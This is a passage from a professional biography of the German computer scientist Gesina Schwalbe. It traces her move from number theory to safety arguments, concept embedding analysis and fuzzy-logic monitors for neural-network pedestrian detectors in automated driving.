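# Gesina Schwalbe: a professional biography

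## How did Gesina Schwalbe come from mathematics to the safety of driving software?

Gesina Schwalbe is a German computer scientist who works on making neural networks, the programs behind most current image recognition, easier for people to inspect and correct. Since April 2026 she has been junior professor for explainable artificial intelligence at Ulm University. The university advertised the post, in *Assistant Professor (W1) of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, as an entry-grade professorship with a tenure track to W3, the highest professorial grade in Germany. On her homepage, Schwalbe names safe perception for automated driving and robotics as the use that guides her research. She came to it from pure mathematics, through a doctorate at the car-parts supplier Continental.

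### Mathematics

The public traces of Schwalbe's studies are a handful of files on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In *Publications*, the list on her homepage, she refers readers there for her mathematical theses, term papers and talks. The account gesina holds notes for seminar talks at the University of Regensburg, lecture notes on numerical mathematics from the winter of 2014/15, a small C program and a bachelor's thesis in German. The program evaluates B-splines, which are smooth curves made by joining pieces of polynomials. The thesis, whose entry has no date, is about Néron models of elliptic curves and how to develop them from the "Weierstrass model". The plural "theses" suggests that she also wrote a master's thesis, but the account includes only the bachelor's thesis.

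An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a certain kind of cubic equation, for example y² = x³ + 25. Its points can be added, and by the usual rule three points on one straight line sum to zero. Number theorists often study such a curve by reducing it modulo a prime p, which means replacing each coefficient with its remainder after division by p. *ECPack.wl*, a paper on a software package for these curves, calls the result "a local snapshot of the curve".

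For most primes p, the reduced curve is again an elliptic curve. The exceptions depend on the discriminant, a number computed from the curve's coefficients. For y² = x³ + b, it is −432b². According to *ECPack.wl* (2026), the reduced curve stays smooth unless p divides the discriminant, in which case it has a singular point.

For p = 5, the curve y² = x³ + 15625 reduces to y² = x³, because 15625 is 5⁶. The reduced curve has a sharp point at the origin, but this comes only from the choice of equation. Substituting x = 25X and y = 125Y gives Y² = X³ + 1, whose discriminant, −432, is not divisible by 5. Lorenzini works through a general version of this case in *Néron Models* (2017).

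No such substitution helps with y² = x³ + 25. One could delete the sharp point at (0, 0), but the solution (0, 5) reduces to that point. Streng (2007) uses an example of this type in *Néron Models of Elliptic Curves* to show why the Weierstrass equation alone is not enough.

A Néron model repairs this by extending the curve to the bad primes so that the result is smooth, points can still be added and no rational solution is lost. The reduced curve may then have several pieces, however, and (0, 5) lands on one of the extra ones. Stein (2003), in *Abelian Varieties*, asks whether any notion of a "good" model exists at the bad primes. André Néron showed in the early 1960s that it does, and his definition allows only one such model per curve. To construct it from the Weierstrass equation, as in the title of Schwalbe's thesis, one replaces singular points with new curves until the whole surface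 is regular, collapses the superfluous curves, and keeps the smooth points of what remains.

This mathematics has little to do with image recognition. Néron's definition determines its object completely, and a theorem guarantees that the object exists. Nobody can write a comparable definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so engineers use programs that learn from examples. The mathematics in Schwalbe's later papers is mostly linear algebra and logic.

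### Continental and Bamberg

Schwalbe changed fields some time between the winter of 2014/15 and the summer of 2019. The gesina account has two undated items from the new field. One is a simplified version of Mask R-CNN, a network design for finding and outlining objects in images, which she adapted to handwriting. The other is a talk on the safety assurance of neural networks.

The earliest dated sign of Schwalbe's move into driving safety is a talk she gave with Jing Xiao on June 27, 2019, at a conference of the German car industry's association, the VDA, in Potsdam. It covered safety arguments for highly automated driving systems that use machine learning. In her doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwalbe, 2022), she thanks Xiao as a mentor at Continental, so she had probably joined the company by the time of the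 talk. Her homepage gives no starting date. On September 4, 2019, she described her path to visitors at a trial course in mathematics under the title "From Mathematics to PhD Student in Machine Learning". A paper for a doctoral forum followed the same month, written with her supervisor, Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg.

In Germany, only universities and a few comparable institutions can award doctorates. In an industrial doctorate, a company therefore employs the candidate and usually supplies the practical problem, while a professor supervises the research and the university examines it. Schwalbe had a line manager at Continental and a supervisor at Bamberg. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy provided part of the funding through KI Absicherung, a project on showing that AI-based perception in automated driving is safe. The software she developed with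 a colleague appeared under Continental's name on GitHub.

She submitted her thesis for the degree of Doctor of Natural Sciences (Dr. rer. nat.) on April 13, 2022, and defended it on October 24. Schmid was also the first reviewer, and Gerald Lüttgen headed the examining board. The second reviewer was Diedrich Wolter, whose research group at Lübeck she joined in 2024, according to her staff page there, *Dr. Gesina Schwalbe*.

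The thesis is cumulative, meaning that it collects separate papers and ties them together with a long introduction. It contains five peer-reviewed papers and three that were still preprints in April 2022. Most have several authors, and each joint paper comes with a note on her share. She supplied all the content for two 2020 papers with Martin Schels, another of her Continental mentors, and more than half for a paper with six coauthors on safety arguments.

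An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the supplier paying Schwalbe hoped to sell automated driving, and so had an interest in her finding that neural networks can be made safe. Outside examiners and peer review are the usual safeguards against such bias. It also counts in her favour that she ends her summary by saying that gaps in the evidence remain and must be filled to make a convincing safety argument.

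### A car that brakes for pedestrians

The thesis illustrates the problem Continental gave her with a running example, an emergency brake assistant. A camera in the car takes pictures of the street, and a neural network draws a box around each person it detects. Other software estimates each person's distance and tracks them from one picture to the next. A monitor checks the network's output, and a final component decides whether to brake.

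If this system misses a pedestrian, the car may hit that person, and if it brakes for a pedestrian who is not there, the driver behind may run into the car. The network assigns a confidence to each box. Engineers can make the system more cautious by lowering the confidence at which the car brakes, but this will generally mean more false alarms as well as fewer missed pedestrians.

The network in the example is a deep neural network (DNN), a program made of many layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on if it is positive. Units in the first layer receive pixel values, and later layers receive the output of earlier ones. A computer sets the weights during training. It compares the network's boxes with boxes that people have drawn, shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many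 times. For images, engineers commonly use a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so it processes a leg on the left the same way as a leg on the right.

When such a network misses a pedestrian, an engineer can print out every weight and intermediate number, but these numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. A single unit usually helps encode several things, and any one thing, such as a leg, is spread over many units. This is why people call the network a black box. Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*, an interview with the Bremen computer scientist Rolf Drechsler, contrasts this with the early decades of AI, when programmers wrote rules such as "a chair has four legs, a seat and a back". Anyone could follow those rules, but they failed on real-world exceptions.

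The opacity matters because a network can be right for bad reasons. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training pictures are on zebra crossings, the network might respond to the stripes, do well on test pictures from the same collection, and miss a child who steps out between parked cars.

Explainable AI (XAI) seeks methods that would reveal such a fault. One common method colours the pixels that contributed most to a decision. Colour on the pedestrian's legs rather than on the stripes would be reassuring, but the viewer would still have to guess what the network had detected there. For her doctorate, Schwalbe chose another approach, which looks inside the network for traces of things that people have words for, such as "leg" or "head". Engineers can then compare the results with common knowledge about pedestrians, for instance that heads are usually attached to a person. However, many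 explanations are simplified approximations of the network, and an approximation can agree with the network on every picture tried but differ on the next one.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Before a brake assistant goes on sale, its maker has to show that the risk of harm is low enough. The maker usually does this with a safety argument, also called a safety case, which is a structured chain of reasoning backed by documented evidence. The main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Engineers break it down into narrower claims, for example that the car rarely misses a pedestrian at night or rarely brakes without cause on a fast road, until each claim is small enough to support directly. Schwalbe, following the safety researchers Bishop and Bloomfield, counts as evidence a sound development process, protective design features, and the results of tests, inspections and formal proofs.

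The international standard ISO 26262 sets the rules for this work on the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers begin with the hazards, which here are failing to brake and braking for no reason. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation arises, and how well the people involved could still avert the harm. The rating gives a level from A to D, with stricter methods required at higher levels, or no special level if the risk is small. The engineers then derive safety goals from the hazards, software requirements from the goals, and the design and code from the requirements. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code and to the test that checks it. Reviewers inspect the code, and testers measure how much of it their tests have exercised.

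This suits a function that converts a brake command into brake pressure. A reviewer can read the code line by line and see what happens in each case. If the function works at 30 and 50 kilometres per hour, and the code treats all speeds alike, it will almost certainly work at 40.

Hardly any of that applies to the network that detects pedestrians. Its code is a short routine for multiplying and adding, the same for every picture, so a single test image can run nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about the weights. No line of the code corresponds to the requirement "detect a pedestrian who is half hidden by a van". A network that succeeds on two similar pictures may still fail on a third, since tiny changes to an image can alter its answer.

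ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, but a network can overlook a pedestrian even when every part of the car works as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of harm, but in 2019 it existed only in a preliminary version. The industry also had little field experience. Schwalbe writes that when she began, it was unclear how to amend and structure a safety argument for a system whose safety relies on such a network.

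## What did she do at Continental and in the KI Absicherung project?

Schwalbe's papers from these years give her address as Continental's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory in Regensburg. Her line manager, Stefan Voget, had already published a paper on safety cases for artificial intelligence in cars, written with Alexander Rudolph and Jürgen Mottok in 2018. In her acknowledgements, Schwalbe thanks Voget for his trust and high expectations, her mentor Martin Schels for frank feedback, and her other mentor, Jing Xiao, for guidance on safety assurance in particular.

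At Continental she worked out what a convincing safety argument for a pedestrian detector would have to contain, and she developed methods for producing some of the evidence. These methods became the core of her doctorate. The argument went through several versions, two of them written with Schels, before she published the fullest one with colleagues from KI Absicherung.

### The project

KI Absicherung, roughly "AI assurance", ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, it had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million, of which the federal economics ministry paid €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the project, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute, coordinated the science. Audi, BMW and Opel took part, as did Continental and its competitors Bosch, Valeo and ZF. KI Absicherung was the first of four AI projects in a VDA initiative.

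The partners wanted a common method for showing that AI functions in highly automated cars are safe, and chose pedestrian detection as the test case. *KI Absicherung* (Gimm and Schicktanz, 2022), the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on its share of the work, describes how the partners divided the job. One group built the detectors, all of them DNNs. Another generated artificial street scenes, which are useful because the exact position of each pedestrian is known. A third group collected methods for finding and reducing weaknesses in the detectors, and a fourth tried to combine the results into a safety argument.

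Fraunhofer IAIS describes the main result as an industry consensus on how to build such an argument from evidence. This is the assessment of one of the project's own leaders, but a consensus among competing manufacturers and suppliers would be useful even if the method were imperfect. The partners did not prove that any detector was safe. Gimm and Schicktanz report that the group responsible for the argument did not claim a complete proof for a particular detector. The group also assumed from the start that such a detector would be hard to defend as safe without additional measures outside the detector.

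Schwalbe's best-documented contribution is a 2020 paper for a workshop at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. Her six coauthors came from Volkswagen, Bosch, Valeo, the engineering firm Automotive Safety Technologies and the University of Rome Tor Vergata. Schwalbe supplied more than half of the content, created the outline and figures, and wrote most of the text. Her coauthors wrote the passages on building the network, on protective measures in the rest of the car, and on validation.

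Her contribution to "Inspect, Understand, Overcome", a 2021 survey of practical methods for AI safety, is much harder to determine. She is 34th of its 41 authors, but the names after the first are in roughly alphabetical order, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed. She lists the survey as related work rather than as part of her thesis.

### Why ordinary methods fall short

IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, recommends against using AI in safety-critical functions. Carmakers who want to use DNNs anyway need to know which of their usual methods still work. Schwalbe gives three reasons why these methods are not enough: there is little field experience with DNNs, they make new kinds of error, and they are opaque to human auditors.

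Engineers often argue that a component is safe by citing its record on the road, which may take years to build up even for a mass-produced part. DNN-based perception in highly automated cars had no such record, and there was no approved system to compare a new one with. This also matters for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because under one common rule, a new system must be at least as safe as an existing one. Schwalbe suggests comparing an automated car with a car driven by a human.

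The new kinds of error, such as relying on zebra crossings or being oversensitive to tiny changes, come from learning by example. They are also more awkward to fix than errors in ordinary software, where a programmer can add a check for a special case and leave the rest alone. Retraining a network on the pedestrians it missed may change its behaviour on unrelated pictures, so the engineers would have to verify the whole network again.

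Opacity hampers computer proofs as well as human auditors. The proof tools of the time needed each requirement stated as limits on the numerical outputs of the network's units. An engineer can rarely translate "detect a pedestrian behind a van" into such limits, because the outputs aren't labeled with what they represent.

In January 2020 Schwalbe and Schels published a survey of the available methods. They sorted them by the stage of development at which engineers could use them: setting requirements, building the network, verifying it against the requirements, and looking for overlooked requirements. They also noted which methods worked only for certain kinds of machine learning.

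Some of the tools they found give guarantees. A solver, for instance, can turn a network and a claim about it into a system of equations and search for a counterexample. But most of the efficient tools dealt only with stability (whether small changes to the input alter the result), and the more general solvers were slow. Schwalbe and Schels also found few tested ways to check that a set of training pictures represents the real world, or that two networks differ enough for one to serve as a backup for the other. They compared the methods without trying them out, so the survey is more useful for finding gaps than for choosing a method.

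### Three types of error

The SAFECOMP paper starts from the ways a DNN can go wrong. Schwalbe made this more precise in her thesis by comparing a set of pictures on which the network does well, by default its training data, with another set on which it does considerably worse. The difference between the two sets determines the type of error.

If they differ in a few features that people can easily describe, such as darkness or rain, the problem is poor generalisation. If the difference has no meaning to a human viewer, the network lacks robustness. Such differences include faulty pixels, dust on the lens, and patterns an attacker designed to fool the network.

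The remaining type is faulty internal logic, where the errors follow a rule. One network might detect a pedestrian below every traffic light. Another might miss people when only their heads are visible, because it hasn't learned to connect heads with people.

The boundaries between these types are not sharp. Rain appears in the thesis both as an example of poor generalisation and as a disturbance that a robust network should withstand, and Schwalbe acknowledges that some generalisation errors are close to errors of logic. This overlap does little harm if the aim is to make sure engineers check for every type of error, though it would matter more if they wanted to count errors by type.

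### From the safety goal to the evidence

Schwalbe and her coauthors split the part of the safety argument that concerns the network into three claims, one for each type of error, and then split these again. For example, they divide robustness into resistance to attacks, changes in the camera, and natural disturbances such as fog. They match each branch with evidence from development, testing, or safeguards that operate while the car is driving. The table gives examples from her papers.

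| Type of error | What the maker has to show | Development | Testing | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The detector works in all relevant conditions | Collect training pictures that cover these conditions | Measure misses separately for each condition | Flag pictures very unlike the training data |
| Lack of robustness | Slight disturbances do not change the result | Add disturbed pictures to the training data | Search for disturbances that do change it | Filter noise out of the picture |
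| Faulty internal logic | The network uses relevant concepts and combines them correctly | Build known rules into the training | Compare what the network has learned with such rules | Check the results for plausibility |

Pedestrians hidden up to the neck, for example behind a parked car, illustrate how a branch works. Suppose a detector misses 2% of all pedestrians but 30% of these. If they make up 1% of pedestrians, their misses account for only 0.3 percentage points of the overall rate, and an engineer who looked only at that rate could easily overlook them.

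This case belongs under internal logic in the template. The claim that the network's logic is sound has two parts, that the network represents heads and that a head leads it to report a person. For each part, engineers can test the network against a rule they wrote beforehand, or extract what it has learned and have an expert judge whether that makes sense.

During development, the engineers can require a minimum number of training pictures in which only the head is visible. In testing, they can measure the network's misses on such pictures separately. They can also use concept embedding analysis, the subject of Schwalbe's doctorate, to find out whether the network doesn't represent the head internally or represents it but still produces no detection. The two cases may need different remedies.

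On the road, a monitor can apply the rule that every pixel belonging to a head must also belong to a person. When it finds a head without a person, it can alert the component that decides about braking, which might slow the car gently. But if the monitor looks for heads in the internal outputs of the network it is monitoring, it will miss any head that leaves no trace in those outputs. This is one reason to want several kinds of evidence in each branch.

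### What such an argument cannot show

Schwalbe and her coauthors concluded that testing alone could not give enough confidence in a DNN, and that good development practice could not make up for this while there was so little experience to draw on. They therefore recommended using every kind of evidence. They left open how much each method reduces the risk, so a reader of a finished argument of this type can see that every branch has support but cannot work out how often the car will hit a pedestrian.

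The template also cannot guarantee that the list of errors is complete. It covers the weaknesses researchers had described by 2020, and it leaves out hardware faults and ordinary programming errors, which other parts of the safety case have to address. Nobody can check that the tests cover everything a camera may encounter in a city, because no full description of it exists.

By May 2023, when she gave an overview talk to the Safe and Secure AI Community, Schwalbe was paying more attention to data. Her slides, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), list twelve "safety concerns", half of them about data, including wrong labels, changes in the world since the engineers collected the pictures, and rare but critical situations. The list resembles one that Oliver Willers and colleagues published in 2020. In her thesis, she had called their list a good starting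 point but objected that it came without an argument for its completeness, and her slides don't give one for her list either.

The talk sets a stricter standard for evidence. A method must measure what the claim requires, it must be known to work, and the engineers must apply it correctly. For claims about performance, Schwalbe also asks for representative test data and statistical significance. For example, if a detector finds all the pedestrians in 300 independent tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of them. To support a miss rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the engineer would need about 300,000 tests without a miss, and the result would still hold only for streets like those in the tests.

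*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes established procedures, such as testing against requirements, as impossible for AI-based systems, and instead seeks evidence that engineers have dealt with known weaknesses of AI. Schwalbe, by contrast, kept testing as one source of evidence among several. Her position seems more sensible, since a test on partly hidden pedestrians can expose a bad detector, even if passing it does not prove that a detector is good. Both approaches can only cover weaknesses someone has thought of.

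A more general objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the product approved, and may look harder for support than for counterexamples. One response is to include counterarguments, or "defeaters", in the case and require an answer to each. Fraunhofer IKS, another research institute from the project, now offers this as a service, along with estimates of how much confidence the evidence justifies (*Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*). This should make safety cases less one-sided, provided that somebody other than the manufacturer can propose defeaters.

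### Standards since the project

When Schwalbe submitted her thesis in 2022, experts were still drafting ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. That June, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the KI Absicherung partners would bring their results to the committee responsible for it. The announcement doesn't show how much the committee adopted, or whether any of what it adopted came from Schwalbe.

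ISO/PAS 8800 has since become part of industry practice. Fraunhofer IKS offers to build safety cases that comply with it, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to watch for previously unknown risks after a car goes on sale, and Fraunhofer IKS uses data from the road to update the safety case. The monitors in Schwalbe's template catch individual errors, whereas this data can also show that an assumption behind the safety argument was wrong. However, some of the evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

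The German government is still funding research on the same problem. In March 2025, DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* announced Safe AI Engineering, a project with 24 partners that builds on KI Absicherung and its sister projects. DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* puts the budget at €34.5 million over three years, half of it public money, and describes the goal as a new standard for safeguarding AI-based vehicle functions. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the test case is again pedestrian detection, now in three stages of increasing complexity.

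## What did her doctoral research at Bamberg find?

In her safety argument, Schwalbe asked for evidence that a network represents concepts such as "head" and combines them correctly. She tried to supply that evidence in her doctoral research. The main hypothesis of her thesis is that concept embedding analysis can contribute substantially to a safety argument by checking requirements based on symbolic knowledge, which is knowledge stated in named concepts and rules. Ute Schmid supervised the thesis, which contains eight papers. Two, the survey of safety methods and the SAFECOMP paper, belong to Schwalbe's work on the safety argument. The others are four experimental papers and two reviews of explainability research. The experiments, published between 2020 and 2022, used networks that were standard at the time.

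People can state much of what they know about pedestrians, for instance that arms and legs are limbs and that people rarely fly. A network that contradicts such knowledge may make dangerous mistakes, so Schwalbe wants engineers to look for contradictions. They cannot do this directly because the network's internal outputs are unlabelled. She concludes that engineers cannot be confident enough in a network's safety without examining its internal workings.

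Authorities can license human drivers without looking inside their heads because they have a century of accident records and know roughly which mistakes people make. Nobody had such records for driving networks in 2022, so her conclusion was reasonable then. It would become weaker if networks built up a long record.

### Finding a concept in a network

Schwalbe started from Net2Vec, a method Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi published in 2018. An engineer who wants to know whether a pedestrian detector represents legs, for example, collects pictures with the leg pixels marked, runs them through the trained network without changing its weights, and records the output of one layer.

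In a convolutional network, this output forms a coarse grid over the picture. Each cell of the grid contains a list of numbers, one for each of the layer's filters, and a layer may have hundreds of filters. If a is the list for one cell, Net2Vec computes the score

σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·a is the sum of the numbers in the list, each multiplied by its weight. Adding b shifts this sum, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a layer with three filters has the output (2, 0.5, 1) at one cell, the weights are (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −2. The total is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. Net2Vec enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above 0.5 as "leg", so it would mark this region.

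Training adjusts only w and b until the marked pixels match the labels as well as possible. The final w is the concept vector for "leg", the direction in which a cell's output has to move for "leg" to become more likely.

The quality score is the overlap between the marked pixels M and the labelled pixels L, called intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two sets share no pixels. The same error in position lowers the score more for small objects. If the model marks a leg 20 pixels wide and 60 high two pixels too far to the side, the IoU is 0.82, but the same shift on an eye of 4 by 4 pixels gives 0.33.

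Engineers can also compare two concepts by the angle between their vectors v and w. The cosine similarity, v·w / (‖v‖‖w‖), is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. One would expect "arm" to be closer to "leg" than to "eye".

A good IoU shows that the layer contains enough information to locate legs, but not that later layers use it to detect people. A bad IoU is also ambiguous, since the information may be missing or the training of w may have gone wrong.

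### Why Net2Vec?

Schwalbe set out the alternatives in two reviews. She wrote the broader one, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), with Bettina Finzel, who had worked with Schmid on explanations for medical decisions. Schwalbe and Finzel merged the classifications from earlier surveys of XAI into one and sorted more than fifty methods into it as examples. They contributed equally, and the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* published the review in January 2023.

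The narrower review, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), defines the field and compares more than thirty methods. Its definition covers only methods that link a concept to a vector or region in a layer's output, using a simple model that holds for all pictures. This excludes the popular heatmaps, which highlight the pixels behind a single decision.

Several methods that fit the definition didn't suit her purpose. Some build the concepts into the network, so they can't be used to check one that a company has already trained. Others group similar patches of pictures and leave people to name the groups. This can show what the network has learned, but a safety engineer has to check concepts chosen in advance. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, works with chosen concepts, but it tests the picture as a whole and doesn't locate the leg. Net2Vec had none of these drawbacks,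 and because it uses a weighted sum, the checking tool adds little complexity of its own.

### Changes to the method

Net2Vec did not work well enough on parts of objects. Its inventors reported an average IoU below 0.05 for them, a score that marking every pixel in the image can match. Schwalbe (2021) confirmed this figure in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*.

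She found much better training settings by trying out combinations. Her version updates the weights after every 8 pictures instead of the original's 64, and takes larger steps with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight. It also trains on a measure of overlap, which matters because an eye covers so few pixels that a model can be right about nearly every pixel in a picture by marking nothing.

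The other obstacle was memory. Net2Vec first set all but the highest 0.5% of each filter's outputs to zero, and finding the cut-off required holding the outputs for the whole dataset in memory at once. This was impractical for large detectors and high-resolution pictures. Schwalbe left out the cut-off and saw no difference in the results. To her knowledge, she was the first to apply concept embedding analysis to object detectors.

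She also needed labels. MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, includes marked joints and facial features for more than 150,000 people, but no outlines of their arms or legs. She drew lines between the joints for limbs and dots for eyes, hands and feet. This took little effort, but the labels only roughly matched the body parts.

Kim and colleagues had noticed that two training runs can give quite different vectors for the same concept. Schwalbe therefore scaled the vectors from several runs to the same length and averaged them. The averaged model did at least as well as a typical single run. Research on stability continued, for example in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023).

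### Traffic signs and faces

Schwalbe's first experiment, published with Martin Schels in January 2020, used a small network with four convolutional layers. The network sorted 48-by-48-pixel pictures of German traffic signs into 15 classes with 98.2% accuracy. Schwalbe and Schels looked in the third layer for the digits on the speed-limit signs. A single cell there covers too little of the sign to distinguish a "3" from a "5", whose lower halves look alike, so they used blocks of three by four cells.

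For the digit "3", the average IoU over ten runs depended heavily on how they trained the model. It was 0.09 with a standard error measure and rose to 0.47 when they first trained the model on equal numbers of blocks with and without the digit. Training directly on overlap gave 0.33 without that preparation. They could set more than half of the vector's weights to zero without harm, so the network seems to have encoded the digit in relatively few filters.

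Schels and Schwalbe wanted to use these vectors to retrain networks to rely on chosen concepts, and to split a large network into smaller, separately testable ones at layers whose outputs people can interpret. The experiment tested only the first step, finding the concept.

Later in 2020, Schwalbe and Johannes Rabold were equal first authors of *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, with Schmid as third author. ILP stands for inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Rabold and Schmid had already used it to explain the decisions of black-box programs. In this paper, the three of them used it to replace a large part of a network with rules that a person can read.

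Schwalbe was responsible for the concept analysis. She used computer-generated pictures to look for facial features in three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50. For each feature she chose the layer with the best score and trained the model to mark only the feature's centre, so that rules learned later could refer to its position. The three authors then selected pictures on which the network was close to changing its answer. A program called Aleph used the positions of the features in these pictures to learn rules that reproduced the network's decisions. One such rule might read, "The picture shows a face if it contains an eye above a nose."

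Schwalbe reports that the rules closely matched the networks. An inspector could read the rules and notice, for instance, that a network does not use the features' relative positions. But generated faces are much simpler than street scenes. The rules can also contain only concepts that somebody has supplied, so they could not show that a network relied on something else, such as the background.

### Does a person's size matter?

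A pedestrian fifty metres away takes up far fewer pixels than one at the kerb. If a detector had learned separate representations for near and distant legs, one might be much worse. In the 2021 paper, Schwalbe tested for separate representations in AlexNet and VGG16, which classify whole pictures, and in Mask R-CNN, a large object detector.

MS COCO has no labels for how far away people are, so she estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between joints, assuming standard body proportions. This worked for about 46% of the people. She sorted those people into "far", "middle" and "close" groups, each with at least 10,000 training examples of each body part, and trained models for eyes, arms, hands, legs and feet.

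Models trained on people of all sizes did about equally well on the three groups, once she allowed for the lower IoU scores that small objects tend to get. For AlexNet and VGG16, she also trained separate models for each group. According to the thesis, the vectors for "far" and "close" were the least alike, but still very similar. She concluded that the networks represented body parts mostly independently of size.

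This result is reassuring but limited. The allowance for small objects could hide a modest bias, and she had to leave out the smallest figures, which are hardest to detect. The detector may also still find distant people less reliably than near ones, because its later layers could process them differently.

The same paper compared the vectors' directions. No two body parts had a negative similarity, "eye" was the least like the others, and the closest pairs were arm with hand and leg with foot. This matches common sense, but the labels probably contributed to the result, because the dot for a hand sits at the end of the line for an arm, so the two concepts shared some pixels.

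### A rule for missed pedestrians

The most direct test of the main hypothesis came last, when Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, built a monitor that looks for body parts without a person. Christian Wirth, a colleague at Continental, co-developed the software for the thesis. Schwalbe contributed more than 90% of the paper, and her coauthors worked on calibration, which means making a model's confidence match how often it is right.

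The monitor checks the rule "a body part belongs to a detected person" at every pixel. It uses fuzzy logic, in which each half of the rule can take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only true or false, so the monitor can use the confidence of the detector and the concept models without rounding it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept models give a pixel 0.5 for "arm" and 0.8 for "wrist". In one of the versions the paper compares, "arm or wrist" then has the value 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Call this a, and let b be the detector's confidence that the pixel belongs to a person. The truth value of "if a, then b" is

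1 − a + a·b.

If the detector has overlooked the person and b is only 0.2, the rule's value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. The alarm value is 1 minus this, or 0.72, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm. If b is 0.95, the alarm value drops to about 0.05.

Another fuzzy logic formula for "if a, then b" is b/a, capped at 1. The authors rejected it because it caused many false alarms where both values were small. On a patch of empty road with a = 0.05 and b = 0.02, it gives 0.4, so the alarm value is 0.6. The formula they chose gives an alarm value of about 0.05.

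They tested the monitor on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the roughly three times smaller EfficientDet D1, using the 5,000 validation pictures of MS COCO. Its raw material was imperfect, as the IoU of the concept models shows:

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Leg | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.18 | 0.15 |

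Even so, the monitor was fairly good at locating errors. Given one pixel where the detector had missed a person and one where it had not, the monitor assigned the missed pixel the higher alarm value about 83% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 85% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing.

The monitor was much weaker at deciding whether a whole picture contained a serious miss, scoring 63% and 70% on the same measure. For EfficientDet, it could catch 98% of the faulty pictures at one threshold, but about 40% of its alarms were then false. At a stricter threshold, 95% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only about a tenth of the faulty pictures.

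For Mask R-CNN the benefit was smaller still. Schwalbe and her co-authors counted 27.7% of the test pictures as faulty, a share that fits their Mask R-CNN scores. A monitor that raised an alarm on every picture would then have an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught, of 0.43. Their monitor scored 0.47 at best. Their conclusion that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors is fair for individual pixels, but a car could not have relied on this monitor to decide when to brake.

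Fuzzy logic and calibration brought small gains. Fuzzy logic helped more at the default threshold of 0.5, so it could be useful to an engineer who lacks the data to tune the threshold.

The monitor was arguably more useful for choosing pictures for people to examine. In the pictures that broke the rule most clearly, the authors found that Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object divided a person in two, and confused people's features with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. An engineer can respond to such faults by adding suitable training pictures.

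### Limits

Schwalbe and colleagues point out that a broken rule does not always mean the detector made an error, because the concept model may be wrong or the rule may have exceptions. Rules about anatomy can also build in unfair assumptions about what bodies look like. Similarly, the size estimates overestimate children's height, and Schwalbe warns against using them to train models for critical applications.

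In her thesis, Schwalbe conjectures that networks perform better when their internal concepts resemble human ones. Mask R-CNN, for example, was the better detector and had the better concept scores. But it was also the larger network, and a few such comparisons cannot show whether its size or its more human-like concepts explain the better performance.

Her experiments covered single images and trained networks. She lists resistance to disturbances, representative data and changes in the environment among the problems she left open. She also suggested retraining a detector to break fewer rules, so that the monitor would be used to fix faults and not just find them, but she left that experiment for later work.

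## What has she done since the doctorate, at Continental, Lübeck and Ulm?

After defending her thesis in October 2022, Schwalbe stayed at Continental for a little over a year. She moved to the University of Lübeck in January 2024 and to Ulm in April 2026. Since the doctorate she has mostly studied how far engineers can trust concept vectors, and whether concepts can help them correct a network as well as inspect it.

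### Can engineers rely on a concept vector?

Schwalbe's main coauthor in 2023 was Georgii Mikriukov, who worked at Continental and at Anhalt University of Applied Sciences. Christian Hellert of Continental and Korinna Bade of Anhalt joined them on two papers. The federal economics ministry funded both papers through KI Wissen, a project on building knowledge into machine learning.

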